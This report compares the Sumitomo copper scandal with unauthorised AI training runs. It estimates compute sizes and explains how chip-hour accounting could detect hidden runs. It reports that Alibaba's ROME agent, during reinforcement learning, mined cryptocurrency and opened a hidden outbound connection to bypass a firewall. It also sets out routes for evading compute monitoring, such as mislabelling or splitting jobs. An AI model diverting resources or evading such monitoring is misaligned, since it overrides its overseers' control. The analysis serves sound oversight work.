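After Hamanaka's removal, Sumitomo still had large commitments to buy copper at prices agreed earlier, and it lost more on them as the market fell. The company could sell quickly and push the price down further, or sell slowly and risk the price falling for other reasons. Akiyama said at first that it had no immediate plans to sell.

Analysts thought the first estimate was too low, and some guesses were as high as US$4 billion. On 19 September 1996 Sumitomo raised its figure to US$2.6 billion. Its new president, Kenji Miyahara, said the company had nearly finished closing its uncovered positions and did not expect another revision, according to Business Standard's *Sumitomo Admits Larger Loss In Scandal*.

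The fall in the copper price after the announcement probably explains only part of the extra US$800 million. Even the huge position of September 1995 would have lost only about half that amount on a fall of US$200 a tonne. Sumitomo's position in June 1996 may have been quite different, and some of it was in options. The CFTC also asked Sumitomo to stand behind the contracts that Global had traded, and the company reported a significant cost for closing them.

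Sumitomo was rich enough to survive. Dorman (1996), in *Sumitomo losses mount*, reported that its shares had fallen more than 22 per cent since June, but quoted an analyst who still considered its finances as strong as those of Mitsubishi and Mitsui, two rival trading houses. In the year to March 1997, the company made a net loss of ¥148.6 billion, excluding subsidiaries. The Japan Times called this its first annual loss since it was founded in 1919.

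### Hamanaka's sentence and Sumitomo's penalties

Japanese authorities initially hesitated to take the case, on the grounds that the trades had taken place abroad and broken no Japanese law. Forging documents in Tokyo, however, was a crime under Japanese law. Sumitomo filed a complaint in October 1996, and police arrested Hamanaka the next day.

In March 1998, a court sentenced Hamanaka to eight years in prison. Prosecutors had asked for ten, and the maximum was fifteen. The defence had blamed Sumitomo's lax supervision. A higher court rejected his appeal and found "no extenuating circumstances", according to The Independent's *Japan's rogue trader loses appeal*.

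The trial did not settle whether he had manipulated the copper price. British authorities never brought criminal charges over the affair. In its May 1998 settlement with Sumitomo, the US CFTC found manipulation.

Sumitomo's US$150 million payment included a US$125 million penalty, which the CFTC believed was the largest that any US federal agency had collected, according to its *Letter of Transmittal to the U.S. Congress*. The other US$25 million went into an escrow account. People harmed by the manipulation could receive this money for up to four years, after which any remainder would go to the US Treasury (CFTC, 1998).

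The law allowed a penalty of up to three times the gain, or about US$375 million on the CFTC's estimate. The agency accepted less because Sumitomo had cooperated and suffered large losses, and because a settlement avoided long litigation.

### What came from outside and what from Sumitomo's records

Threlkeld's documents, the traders' complaints, the backwardation and the regulators' inquiries all came from outside Sumitomo and gave it reasons to investigate. Apart from Threlkeld's documents, they mainly concerned the size of Sumitomo's trading and the effect on prices. An AI developer's chip supplier could similarly see that its chips were in heavy use without knowing whether the developer had approved the work.

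The hidden losses were discovered through the bank papers and the secret account, which were records of Sumitomo's own money. Some of these records came from banks, but only Sumitomo could compare them with its ledger. It had plenty of chances to do so, since by its own account Hamanaka made as many as 2,000 unauthorised deals in a single year, or about eight every working day.

Sumitomo's internal records were much less useful for working out what had happened. In February 1997, eight months after the confession, Miyahara said that inadequate documents had delayed the company's investigation. *Head of Sumitomo 'repents' by quitting* (Lloyd Parry, 1997) reported Miyahara's admission that Sumitomo had first learned "some facts" about Hamanaka's activities from a BBC television programme.

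## What an unauthorised training run would use, and who could start one

Sumitomo's finance staff uncovered Hamanaka's losses by tracing money. An unapproved training run may leave no money trail, because the company has already bought or rented the chips. But the run still uses chip-hours and electricity, and a short calculation gives the amounts.

### The size formula

Engineers estimate the arithmetic in a training run by multiplying four numbers:

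FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations one chip could do in a second if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips actually reach, which is lower because they spend part of their time fetching numbers from memory and exchanging results with one another.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to filling gaps in its database of AI models, applies the formula to ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. ImageGPT's developers said that a version called iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100, an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. With 86,400 seconds in a day and Epoch AI's assumed utilisation of 30 per cent, the total is about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

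A second method needs no information about the hardware. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter (the internal numbers that training adjusts) for each token (the word fragments it trains on). Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into making a prediction, and about four more go into working out the corrections. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 4.2 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁵ FLOP.

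Outsiders usually have to guess some of these numbers, but a developer can get the number of chips and the seconds they ran from its own logs, and the parameters and tokens from the project's plan. If the two methods give very different results for the same job, either the utilisation is unusual or the job is not the one in the plan.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 200,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and its training jobs reach 40 per cent utilisation. Each chip then does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs 25 billion chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours, so finishing it in 30 days would take about 9,600 chips.

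| | Run of 10²⁵ FLOP | Run of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 6.9 million | 690,000 |
| Chips needed for 30 days | 9,600 | 960 |
| Share of the 200,000 chips | 4.8 per cent | 0.48 per cent |
| Cost at US$2 a chip-hour | US$14 million | US$1.4 million |
| Power at 1.4 kilowatts a chip | 13.5 megawatts | 1.35 megawatts |

A training run with a later deadline needs fewer chips but the same total chip-hours. The larger run would need only about 3,200 chips if it lasted 90 days. A developer that looks only for jobs on many chips would treat the slower and faster versions of this run very differently, although both produce the same model. Total chip-hours are therefore a better measure of a run's size.

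### Current chips

The peak speed in the example is close to that of Nvidia's H100 with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which is still very common though no longer the newest. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's count of known AI clusters, found about 461,000 Hopper chips in operation, compared with about 41,000 of the older A100. The largest group, of 200,000, was at Colossus 1, a data centre built by Elon Musk's xAI. The example's fleet is therefore about the size of one large real site.

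A newer chip does the same work in fewer chip-hours. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100. The run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then take about 4,200 TPUv7s for a month instead of 9,600 H100s. An H100 also works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A developer with several makes of chip therefore cannot measure how much training it has done simply by adding up their hours.

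The 40 per cent utilisation is the middle of the 30 to 50 per cent range that Epoch AI considers typical for large training runs. Denain and Wu assumed less, 15 to 35 per cent. At 20 per cent, the run would need twice as many chips, nearly a tenth of the invented fleet. An employee working without the engineers who tune the company's main runs would probably get closer to 20 per cent, and so would need more chips than the table shows.

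### Prices and power

By late 2026, US$2 was a low price for an hour on an H100. In mid-October an index of transactions stood at US$2.74, while the median advertised price was US$3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The larger run would cost about US$19 million at the transaction price and about US$25 million at the advertised price.

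Newer chips cost more per hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Nvidia's B200 at US$9.52 an hour in late November. A B200 does a little more than twice the arithmetic of an H100, so the run would cost around US$29 million. The US$9.52 figure is an implied price, not an average of real deals, so it may be too high. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also described a sudden oversupply, a sign of weaker demand.

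Even US$29 million is only about half a per cent of the US$5.6 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026. An unauthorised run might also add nothing to a company's bills. A company that has reserved chips for a year pays the supplier the same amount whether they train an approved model, train an unapproved one or sit idle. In that case, the US$29 million measures what the company lost by not using the chips for something else.

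The power figure comes from Epoch AI, which starts with the 700 watts that an H100 can draw. It multiplies this by 1.82 because a server with eight of the chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, of which the chips account for only 5.6. It then multiplies by 1.08 for cooling and other power use in the building, which gives just under 1.4 kilowatts per chip at peak.

At the homes-per-gigawatt rate that Epoch AI uses, 13.5 megawatts would supply more than 10,000 average American homes, but it is only about 0.7 per cent of the 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025. The developer's electricity use might also rise by less than 13.5 megawatts, because many of the chips would have been drawing power for other jobs anyway.

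### Fleets

The largest developers have far more than 200,000 chips. Epoch AI estimated the size of their fleets at the end of 2025 in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak speed. The last column shows the share of each fleet that the month-long run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Share used by the run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 0.6 per cent |
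| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 0.6 per cent |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.8 per cent |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 1.0 per cent |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 1.6 per cent |

The estimates are rough. Google DeepMind's fleet could be between about 1 million and 2.5 million, because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind, outside customers and its other businesses. But the run would take only about 1 per cent of even the lowest figure.

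OpenAI's growth shows how quickly a run of a fixed size can become a small share of a developer's chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. The same run would have occupied about 9 per cent of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2023, 2.5 per cent at the end of 2024 and 0.6 per cent at the end of 2025. Developers' fleets have probably grown since.

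Researchers do not have access to all of those chips. OpenAI's computing in 2025 was divided roughly evenly between research and serving users, so the run would have taken a little over 1 per cent of the research half. That would still not stand out in the total. Epoch AI calculates that a developer with 1 million H100-equivalents could simultaneously carry out dozens of runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

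A secret attempt to match the largest models would be much easier to notice. The first model Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and the group projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 96,000 H100s for a month, or between 5 and 6 per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Using that many chips would probably leave several other teams' jobs waiting in the queue.

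### Why much smaller jobs can matter

The example so far involves training a model from scratch. An employee of an AI developer may be able to use much less computing power by fine-tuning a strong model that the company has already trained. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new data, usually to change what it is good at or how it behaves.

Training the 400-billion-parameter model on its first 4.2 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on another 1 billion tokens would take 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/4,200 as much. On the example's chips, that is about 1,700 chip-hours, which 64 chips could provide in a little over a day. It would cost about US$3,300 at US$2 per chip-hour. The invented fleet supplies 4.8 million chip-hours a day, so the job would use less than 1/2,000 of one day's supply.

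The fine-tuned model would keep most of what the original had learned, so the size of a job indicates how much computing someone used but not how capable the resulting model is. A small job can also undo work the company cares about, for example by training a model to comply with requests it had learned to refuse.

Later training can take more compute than this. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on an AI agent from Alibaba called ROME, describes two stages of continued training, on about 500 billion and 300 billion tokens. The team then fine-tuned the model and applied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Training the invented model on 800 billion tokens would take about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly a fifth of the compute used in its original run.

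Part of a reinforcement learning run can also look like inference, both on the chips and in the logs. The model has to produce many attempts to be scored, and producing them is the same kind of work as answering users.

The same difficulty arises in research on international AI treaties. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concentrated on the size of pre-training because it is sometimes a proxy for risk, but they warned that an agreement might later have to cover post-training or inference. They also warned against ignoring small sites, since several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could work together on one large run. A single group of 5,000 of the example's chips would finish 10²⁵ FLOP in 58 days.

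Their imagined opponent is a government with ample money and expertise. A company checking on its own staff has an easier task, because it owns the chips, can read the code and can ask the person responsible. It also has reason not to treat every 64-chip job as a threat, since its researchers probably start many of them. A sensible rule would consider both the size of a job and the model it starts from. A one-day job that starts from the company's best unreleased model may deserve a closer look than a month-long job that trains a weak model from scratch.

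### Four forms of unsanctioned run

The developer's records could be wrong in several ways, and Sumitomo offers a parallel for each.

| Form | What the developer's records contain | Parallel at Sumitomo |
|---|---|---|
| A: unrecorded | no entry for the job | the trades in Hamanaka's notebooks |
| B: mislabelled | an entry for something other than training, such as inference or a hardware test | the bank loans that he booked as copper trades |
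| C: different from its approval | an entry under an approved training project, though the run has another aim or is much larger | the supply contracts, which were real but made a bet look like a hedge |
| D: wrongly approved | an accurate entry and an approval, from someone who had no right to give it | what the loans would have been if the metals director had consented to them, since only the finance department could |

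These categories describe the records, not the motives. A researcher who types last month's project name out of habit creates a mislabelled or misfiled job without meaning to deceive anyone. A team may also exceed its approval by accident. If a project has approval for 100,000 chip-hours and uses 115,000 because the job kept crashing, its manager has to explain the overrun. If it uses 700,000, it has used enough computing for the smaller run in the worked example, and crashes are no longer a likely explanation. The developer has to decide in advance at what point between those figures a project needs new approval.

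A run can also change form. Suppose a team has approval for a small experiment, likes the result and keeps training. The run no longer matches its approval (form C). The team's leader notices and signs off on the extra chips, but can approve only small experiments, so the run is now wrongly approved (form D). Nobody has lied, and everyone on the team may believe the run is properly authorised.

This last situation could be the hardest to recognise from inside. Anyone who finds a job with no record will know to ask about it, but if the record is accurate and has a manager's name on it, they will see the problem only if they know the limits of that manager's authority. Sumitomo's bank had the same trouble in November 1995, when it accepted proof of Hamanaka's authority to trade copper as proof of his authority to borrow.

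### Who could start a run

Fewer people could start a large run than a small one. Developers rarely publish how many chips each employee may use, so these are estimates based on the numbers above. Most researchers who train models can probably get 64 chips for a day. A team with its own pool of chips might be able to use 960 for a month, though its other work would suffer. Only the people who divide the fleet among teams could ordinarily free 9,600 chips.

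The engineers who run the scheduler may be able to use the chips without submitting a request, or to change the log. At Sumitomo, Hamanaka both placed orders and confirmed them with the brokers. The equivalent here would be an administrator who can start jobs and is the only person in charge of the job log.

Staff who manage inference also deserve attention, because they control around half the chips at a company like OpenAI and must keep some free for busy hours. The jobs they run would normally appear in the records as inference, so a training run among them would be mislabelled (form B) almost by default.

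A large run is also hard for one person to carry out. Somebody has to collect the data, write or adapt the training code and restart the job when chips fail, which is likely to happen often on thousands of chips over several weeks. Anyone who helps could report the run, but only if they know it lacks approval. Staff at Sumitomo's Hong Kong subsidiary helped move hundreds of millions of dollars because they believed they were paying for copper. One person may be able to fine-tune a model on 64 chips without help.

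### How an AI agent diverted Alibaba's chips

An AI agent, meaning a model that can run programs and use other software tools, may now use a company's chips for unapproved purposes, as an employee can. This happened while Alibaba's team was training ROME.

The team was training the agent with reinforcement learning, in which it attempted tasks by writing and running code. It was supposed to stay inside a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which monitors network traffic, reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach other parts of the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses large amounts of calculation to earn digital money.

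The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident and suspected an intruder or a wrong setting for outgoing traffic. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred during episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs for those episodes contained the agent's own commands.

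According to *Let It Flow*, the agent had used some of the chips to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, using a method that can bypass a firewall's protection against incoming traffic. The agent had not been asked to do either, and neither was needed to complete its tasks. The team concluded that the behaviour was a side effect of reinforcement learning combined with freedom to use tools. It responded by building training examples in which an agent is tempted to breach security but acts safely.

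The paper is the team's account of its own system, and its explanation of why the agent behaved this way is a hypothesis. The evidence that the agent was responsible is much stronger, because it comes from two different systems. The team found the cause by reconciling the firewall's record of what left the servers with the training logs of what the agent was doing.

The developer's records showed the chips doing approved work, because the scheduler had assigned them to a training run that the team had started, and the mining took place within that run. The incident is closest to a run that differs from its approval (form C), though the agent was mining rather than training. A check that every job had an approved project would not have detected the mining.

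The warning came to the team from network security, not from anyone studying the training's progress. This is encouraging for a developer with independent monitoring, but such monitoring may miss an unauthorised training run. Mining normally requires contact with computers outside the company, and that contact set off the alarm. A training run can read its data, adjust the model and save the result entirely within the developer's network, in which case a firewall at the edge would detect nothing unusual.

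METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, studied how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use agents internally. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents could plausibly have started small operations there without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden large ones from an active investigation. Such an investigation begins only after somebody becomes suspicious, as Alibaba's team did when the firewall alerts arrived.

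## Whether compute records would show the run

Sumitomo's accountants could have found the trades in Hamanaka's notebooks by comparing the company's ledger with its brokers' statements. An AI developer can similarly compare the chips it has with the jobs it can explain. The result depends on who keeps the records, because the person running a job writes some of them.

### The records one job leaves

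Suppose a researcher trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP without approval, using 960 chips for a month, and describes the job as a test of data filters.

The researcher has to state the right number of chips in the request to the scheduler, because the job will get no more than that. The researcher also enters a project code, which can be wrong because the scheduler cannot check it against the program's purpose. If the project has enough quota left, the job joins the queue, whether or not the project's manager knows about it.

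A scheduler's log contains little about what a job does. *OmniPilot* (2026) used the log of a shared cluster to try to learn which language models people were running. The log covered about 500,000 jobs and recorded how busy the chips were and how each job ended, but not which model a job used. The researchers could identify only 903 jobs that resembled vLLM, a common program for running language models. They chose not to read the users' job scripts, for privacy reasons. A developer could learn more, because a company has much less reason to avoid reading code that its own staff run on its own chips.

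The researcher also has to save the model somewhere. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes an 800-chip cluster in Japan whose designers expected a job training a 70-billion-parameter model on 256 chips to write several terabytes of checkpoints every hour. At two terabytes an hour, one such job would fill the cluster's two petabytes of shared storage in about six weeks unless its owner kept deleting old copies. A test of data filters would not need to write files of that size every hour, so storage records are better evidence of training than the project code.

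Suppliers also bill the developer for rented chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the data cloud providers already collect for billing and fraud detection, including chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network traffic. Each provider has data only on its own chips, not on those in the developer's own buildings. Only the developer can combine all of these records.

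| Record | What it proves | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Request and project code | how the researcher described the job | the researcher |
| Quota | the project had computing left to use | quota administrators |
| Scheduler log | who used which chips, and when | scheduler administrators |
| Stored checkpoints | somebody saved files as large as a model | the researcher and storage administrators |
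| Supplier's bill | the developer had the chips, and in some contracts how many it used | the supplier |

A storage log can still show who wrote a file after its owner has deleted it, if the owner cannot edit the log. A log can likewise show changes to quotas if the person who made them cannot edit it. The bill is the hardest record for an employee to tamper with, but it shows little about use if the developer has reserved the chips at a fixed price.

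### The chip-hour balance

A developer can combine these records in one sum:

available chip-hours = approved work + known idle time + known faults + unexplained remainder

The invented developer with 200,000 chips has 144 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose approved jobs account for 80 per cent of them, known idle time for 14 per cent and known faults for 3 per cent. That leaves 3 per cent, or about 4.3 million chip-hours, unexplained.

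Unexplained chip-hours can have ordinary causes. *BootSeer* (2025), a study of how long jobs hold chips before training begins, covered a cluster that received more than 28,000 jobs in a week, which together requested over 700,000 chips. An error of five minutes in the logged length of every job would alone leave about 58,000 chip-hours a week unexplained. Jobs without a valid project code and chips returned to service without being recorded would add to this.

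A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs 6.9 million chip-hours, too many to fit within the usual remainder of 4.3 million. Added to the usual remainder, it would bring the figure to 11.2 million, or 7.8 per cent. The run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 0.7 million chip-hours, and six such runs would fit within the usual remainder.

The smallest run that exceeds the remainder follows from the speed assumed for each chip, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

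4.32 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This limit rises with the speed of the chips. On chips 2.3 times as fast, like Google's TPUv7, the same 4.3 million hours would be enough for about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that switches to faster chips and keeps its remainder at 3 per cent will therefore be less able to rule out a run of a given size.

The developer can also watch for changes in the remainder. The smaller run would raise it to about 3.5 per cent. That would warrant investigation if the remainder had stayed between 2.9 and 3.1 per cent for a year, but it would not stand out if the remainder normally varied between 2 and 4 per cent.

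Calculating idle time by subtracting the recorded jobs from the available chip-hours would make the balance useless, because any unrecorded run would count as idle time and the remainder would always be zero. Idle time has to be measured on the chips themselves.

The other shortcut is to take the number of available chips from the scheduler. An administrator could remove 960 chips from the scheduler's list and train on them for a month, and the balance for the other 199,040 chips would look normal. Sumitomo's accountants would have made a similar mistake if they had written only to the brokers in the company's ledger. Purchase records and rental contracts give a total that the scheduler's administrators do not control. Nvidia also offers Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service in which a small program on each server reports on that server's chips to a system outside the scheduler.

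### Idle time and faults on real clusters

The example's shares are invented, but the few real figures suggest they are about right. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that servers with AI chips do useful work 75 to 85 per cent of the time, according to the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators. In the example, the other 15 to 25 per cent would be 22 to 36 million chip-hours a month, three to five times what the larger run needs. An error of about a third in the example's 20 million idle chip-hours would be as large as that run.

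Nvidia measured the waste from jobs that held chips on its research clusters without using them. Its staff combined the scheduler's records with activity readings from the chips and counted a job as idle after a full hour without activity. Some idle jobs had stalled, while others were sessions that people had left open or data processing that never needed the chips. Nvidia showed teams their own figures and built a tool to cancel idle jobs automatically. Together with other fixes, these steps cut the waste from about 5.5 per cent to about 1 per cent.

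On the invented fleet, 5.5 per cent would be 7.9 million chip-hours a month, and the scheduler would list all of them as approved work. Nvidia did this to save money and make chips available to researchers, not to catch anyone. For similar commercial reasons, a developer may already have built much of what a balance needs.

The method is spreading beyond chip makers. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) took readings once a second from 756 chips on an academic cluster for 31 days. It separated the energy used by chips with a job from that used by chips without one. But it sorted the jobs into training, inference and other work by looking for keywords in the jobs' own descriptions. That is reasonable for studying energy, though a researcher could get a job misclassified by wording its description differently.

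Failed jobs take up little chip time. On the Japanese cluster, 16.9 per cent of jobs failed, but they accounted for only 0.3 per cent of the time that jobs held chips, because most failed early. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), which used an older data set, counted 4,322 jobs that failed because of chip errors over two and a half years. These failures lost 7,500 server-hours in total, or less than two hours a job. Both clusters are much smaller than a leading developer's fleet, and a fault on a job with thousands of chips can stop all of them at once.

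*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an old but well-known figure from Meta, which reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips. At the same rate per chip, a run on 9,600 chips would stop four or five times a day. Each stop would add records of restarts and repairs, which a person hiding the run would have to explain or remove.

Fault records can be poor, however. Konishi and his co-workers identified 21 faults on their cluster in three months but could not calculate reliable repair times, because their records came from Slack messages with imprecise times. If an administrator at a developer with similar records listed 120 servers, holding 960 chips, as broken for a month, an auditor would struggle to establish whether they had been broken for a month or a day. Repair tickets and deliveries of spare parts would be better evidence.

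### Smaller balances

A developer can detect smaller runs by drawing up a separate balance for each cluster, team and week. The table assumes that the invented fleet has ten equal clusters and that every balance has a remainder of 3 per cent.

| Balance | Available chip-hours | Remainder | Smallest run that exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, one month | 144 million | 4.3 million | 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
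| Whole fleet, one week | 33.6 million | 1.0 million | 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| One cluster, one month | 14.4 million | 432,000 | 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| One cluster, one week | 3.4 million | 101,000 | 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| A team with 2,000 chips, one week | 336,000 | 10,000 | 1.5 × 10²² FLOP |

These limits apply to runs entirely within one balance. The researcher's 960 chips would use about 161,000 chip-hours a week. In a single cluster, that is 4.8 per cent of the week's supply, well above the usual remainder. Spread evenly over all ten clusters, it would be less than half a per cent of each cluster's supply, but the chips would have to exchange their results over slower connections.

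A patient researcher could instead use 100 chips for nine or ten months. A weekly balance would miss this run because it would use only 16,800 chip-hours a week, and a monthly balance for one cluster would miss it too. A balance for the team that owns the chips would show it, because 100 chips are 5 per cent of that team's supply. Balancing each team's chips separately is therefore more useful for detecting slow runs than balancing the whole fleet weekly.

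More balances also mean more false alarms. Weekly balances for ten clusters produce 520 results a year. If ordinary errors push 2 per cent of these over the limit, staff will investigate about ten false alarms a year. Weekly balances for 100 teams would produce 5,200 results and about 104 false alarms. The 2 per cent is a guess, and it is probably too low for small teams, because one stalled job makes up a larger share of their chip time.

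Some training runs use too little compute to show up in any balance of compute records. In an informal benchmark, the Japanese team fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on eight chips in 28 minutes, using less than four chip-hours. The team used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so the saved file can also be small. To detect unapproved fine-tuning on this scale, a developer would do better to log who opens or copies its strongest models, since nobody can fine-tune a model without access to it.

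### Runs that leave the balance intact

This analysis covers only a run with no entry in the records (form A). A run does not affect the balance if somebody has logged it as something else (form B), if it differs from its approval (form C), or if the wrong person approved it (form D). The next table gives the figures for the larger run, in millions of chip-hours, assuming that the run replaces approved work.

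| | Normal month | Run with no entry (A) | Run with an accepted entry (B, C or D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved work | 115.2 | 108.3 | 115.2 |
| Known idle time | 20.2 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Known faults | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Unexplained remainder | 4.3 | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Total | 144.0 | 144.0 | 144.0 |

The compute figures are identical for a normal month and a month with a logged but unsanctioned run. In the second month, 6.9 million of the 115.2 million chip-hours recorded as "approved work" went to a run that the company never properly approved. Hamanaka's invented debts likewise left Sumitomo's accounts in balance.

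Broad project codes make it easy for an unauthorised run to pass as approved work. If a company has a code called "general research" with a budget of several million chip-hours a month, every job under that code counts as approved. Similarly, each trade in the "B" account at Merrill Lynch looked like Sumitomo's business, even when an outside merchant had placed the order. Reconciling the account with the broker's statement would have shown a perfect match.

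A narrow code gives a reviewer limits to check a job against. Suppose a code covers "data filters, models up to 7 billion parameters, 100,000 chip-hours, until 31 March". A job that uses 690,000 chip-hours exceeds that budget whatever it is doing. Checkpoints of several terabytes would also be too large for a model of that size. Narrow codes mean more paperwork and less freedom for researchers, who often do not know in advance which idea will need more computing.

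Reviewing every job by hand would be impractical. At two minutes each, the 28,000 weekly requests in *BootSeer* would take about 930 hours, or the full working week of 23 people. But on the Japanese cluster, the 3.3 per cent of jobs that ran on more than 16 servers took up 73.3 per cent of the chip time, and jobs on more than four servers took up over 95 per cent. If the 28,000 jobs had the same pattern, about 920 a week would run on more than 16 servers, and four people could review them all at ten minutes each.

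That cluster served a single medical language project, so the shares at a large developer may be quite different, though Konishi and colleagues cite earlier studies with the same general pattern. They also found that jobs that users cancelled took up 73.5 per cent of the chip time. People often set a training job to run for longer than necessary and cancel it when the model no longer improves. A reviewer therefore cannot treat a cancelled job as suspicious, even though an employee who wanted to end an unapproved run before anyone noticed would also cancel it.

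A researcher could avoid a review of large jobs by splitting the run into many small ones. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud providers to add up each customer's chip-hours over time and issue a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code. A developer could do the same for each employee and project code. Splitting the run would then not hide it unless the researcher also used several people's accounts.

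Records can also help with wrongly approved runs if they include the approver's name and approval limit. A program could then reject a job of 690,000 chip-hours approved by a team leader whose limit is 100,000. Such a rule cannot detect a run that is the approved size but has a different aim. Someone who knows the project well enough to recognise what does not belong has to read the code or examine the model.

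### Compute accounting in treaty proposals

Researchers studying international AI agreements have worked out a stricter version of the balance, for a government that wants to know that another is not secretly training large models but cannot trust the other's records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes compute accounting as a check on how much computing an operator used and whether its declared work explains a high enough fraction of it. The operator can leave some chip-hours unexplained if it shows that too few remain unverified for a violation.

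Scher and Thiergart describe how an operator might do this:

1. It keeps a register of what its chips do, including the data, settings and checkpoints from each training run.
2. An inspector picks short stretches of a declared run and repeats them from the saved checkpoints in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the declared run probably took place as described.
3. Other chips drop out because they could not have joined a large run. A group of 128 chips with a very slow connection to the outside, for example, can answer users' questions but cannot exchange results quickly enough to train with thousands of others.
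4. The operator adds up the verified and excluded chip-hours and subtracts them from the total.

Repeated calculations leave a gap in this argument. When a chip processes a batch of data, it produces intermediate results that it will need again to work out the corrections to the model. Storing them takes up scarce memory, so engineers often discard some and later recalculate them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 10²⁵ FLOP without repeated calculations and 1.5 × 10²⁵ with them. An operator could falsely claim to have repeated the calculations and use the spare 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for something forbidden.

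An inspector who counts chip-hours instead of operations has to assume a utilisation rate. On the example's chips, a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 5.6 million chip-hours at 50 per cent utilisation and 6.9 million at 40 per cent. If the inspector assumes 50 per cent, an honest operator that reached only 40 has 1.4 million chip-hours it cannot explain. If the inspector assumes 40 per cent, an operator that secretly reached 50 can use those 1.4 million hours for a hidden run of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

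*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using the highest utilisation that operators can achieve in practice, and helping honest operators reach it. It also proposes physical measurements as a second check. Restrictions on connections avoid the difficulty because they prevent a group of chips from joining a large run, however heavily the chips are used.

More detailed records do not fully close the gap either. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor beside each AI chip that would issue "receipts" showing what data the chip had processed and how. It leaves open how to stop an operator from smuggling in extra computing through files that are supposedly training data. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, likewise envisage hardware that gives outsiders a verifiable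 report of the amount of computing. Ansari judged that on-chip metering still needs research. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, but they are meant for debugging and do not resist tampering.

A developer checking on its own staff can avoid much of this, because it does not need a neutral data centre and can measure each job's utilisation instead of assuming it. Repeating 1 per cent of the researcher's 10²⁴ FLOP run would take about 6,900 chip-hours, or US$14,000 at US$2 an hour. The developer could afford to do this for a random sample of large jobs, provided the team has kept the data and checkpoints.

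A similar gap can exist inside a developer. Suppose a project is approved for 6.9 million chip-hours on the assumption of 40 per cent utilisation, but its engineers reach 50 per cent. The project can then complete its planned training with 1.4 million chip-hours left over, enough for two runs of 10²⁴ FLOP within its approved hours. Honest teams will also have a surplus whenever they make their code more efficient. A developer that compares only hours used with hours approved would never learn of the surplus, so it should also compare hours used with the amount of training the project can show it did.

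### What developers have disclosed

Much of the public information on how developers divide their computing comes from documents for investors. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that Anthropic split its US$8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 by purpose. Most went to research and development, and less than a third, by the company's estimate, went to serving customers. Anthropic's accounts can therefore separate at least these broad uses, but the split does not show whether anyone compares the total with a log of individual jobs.

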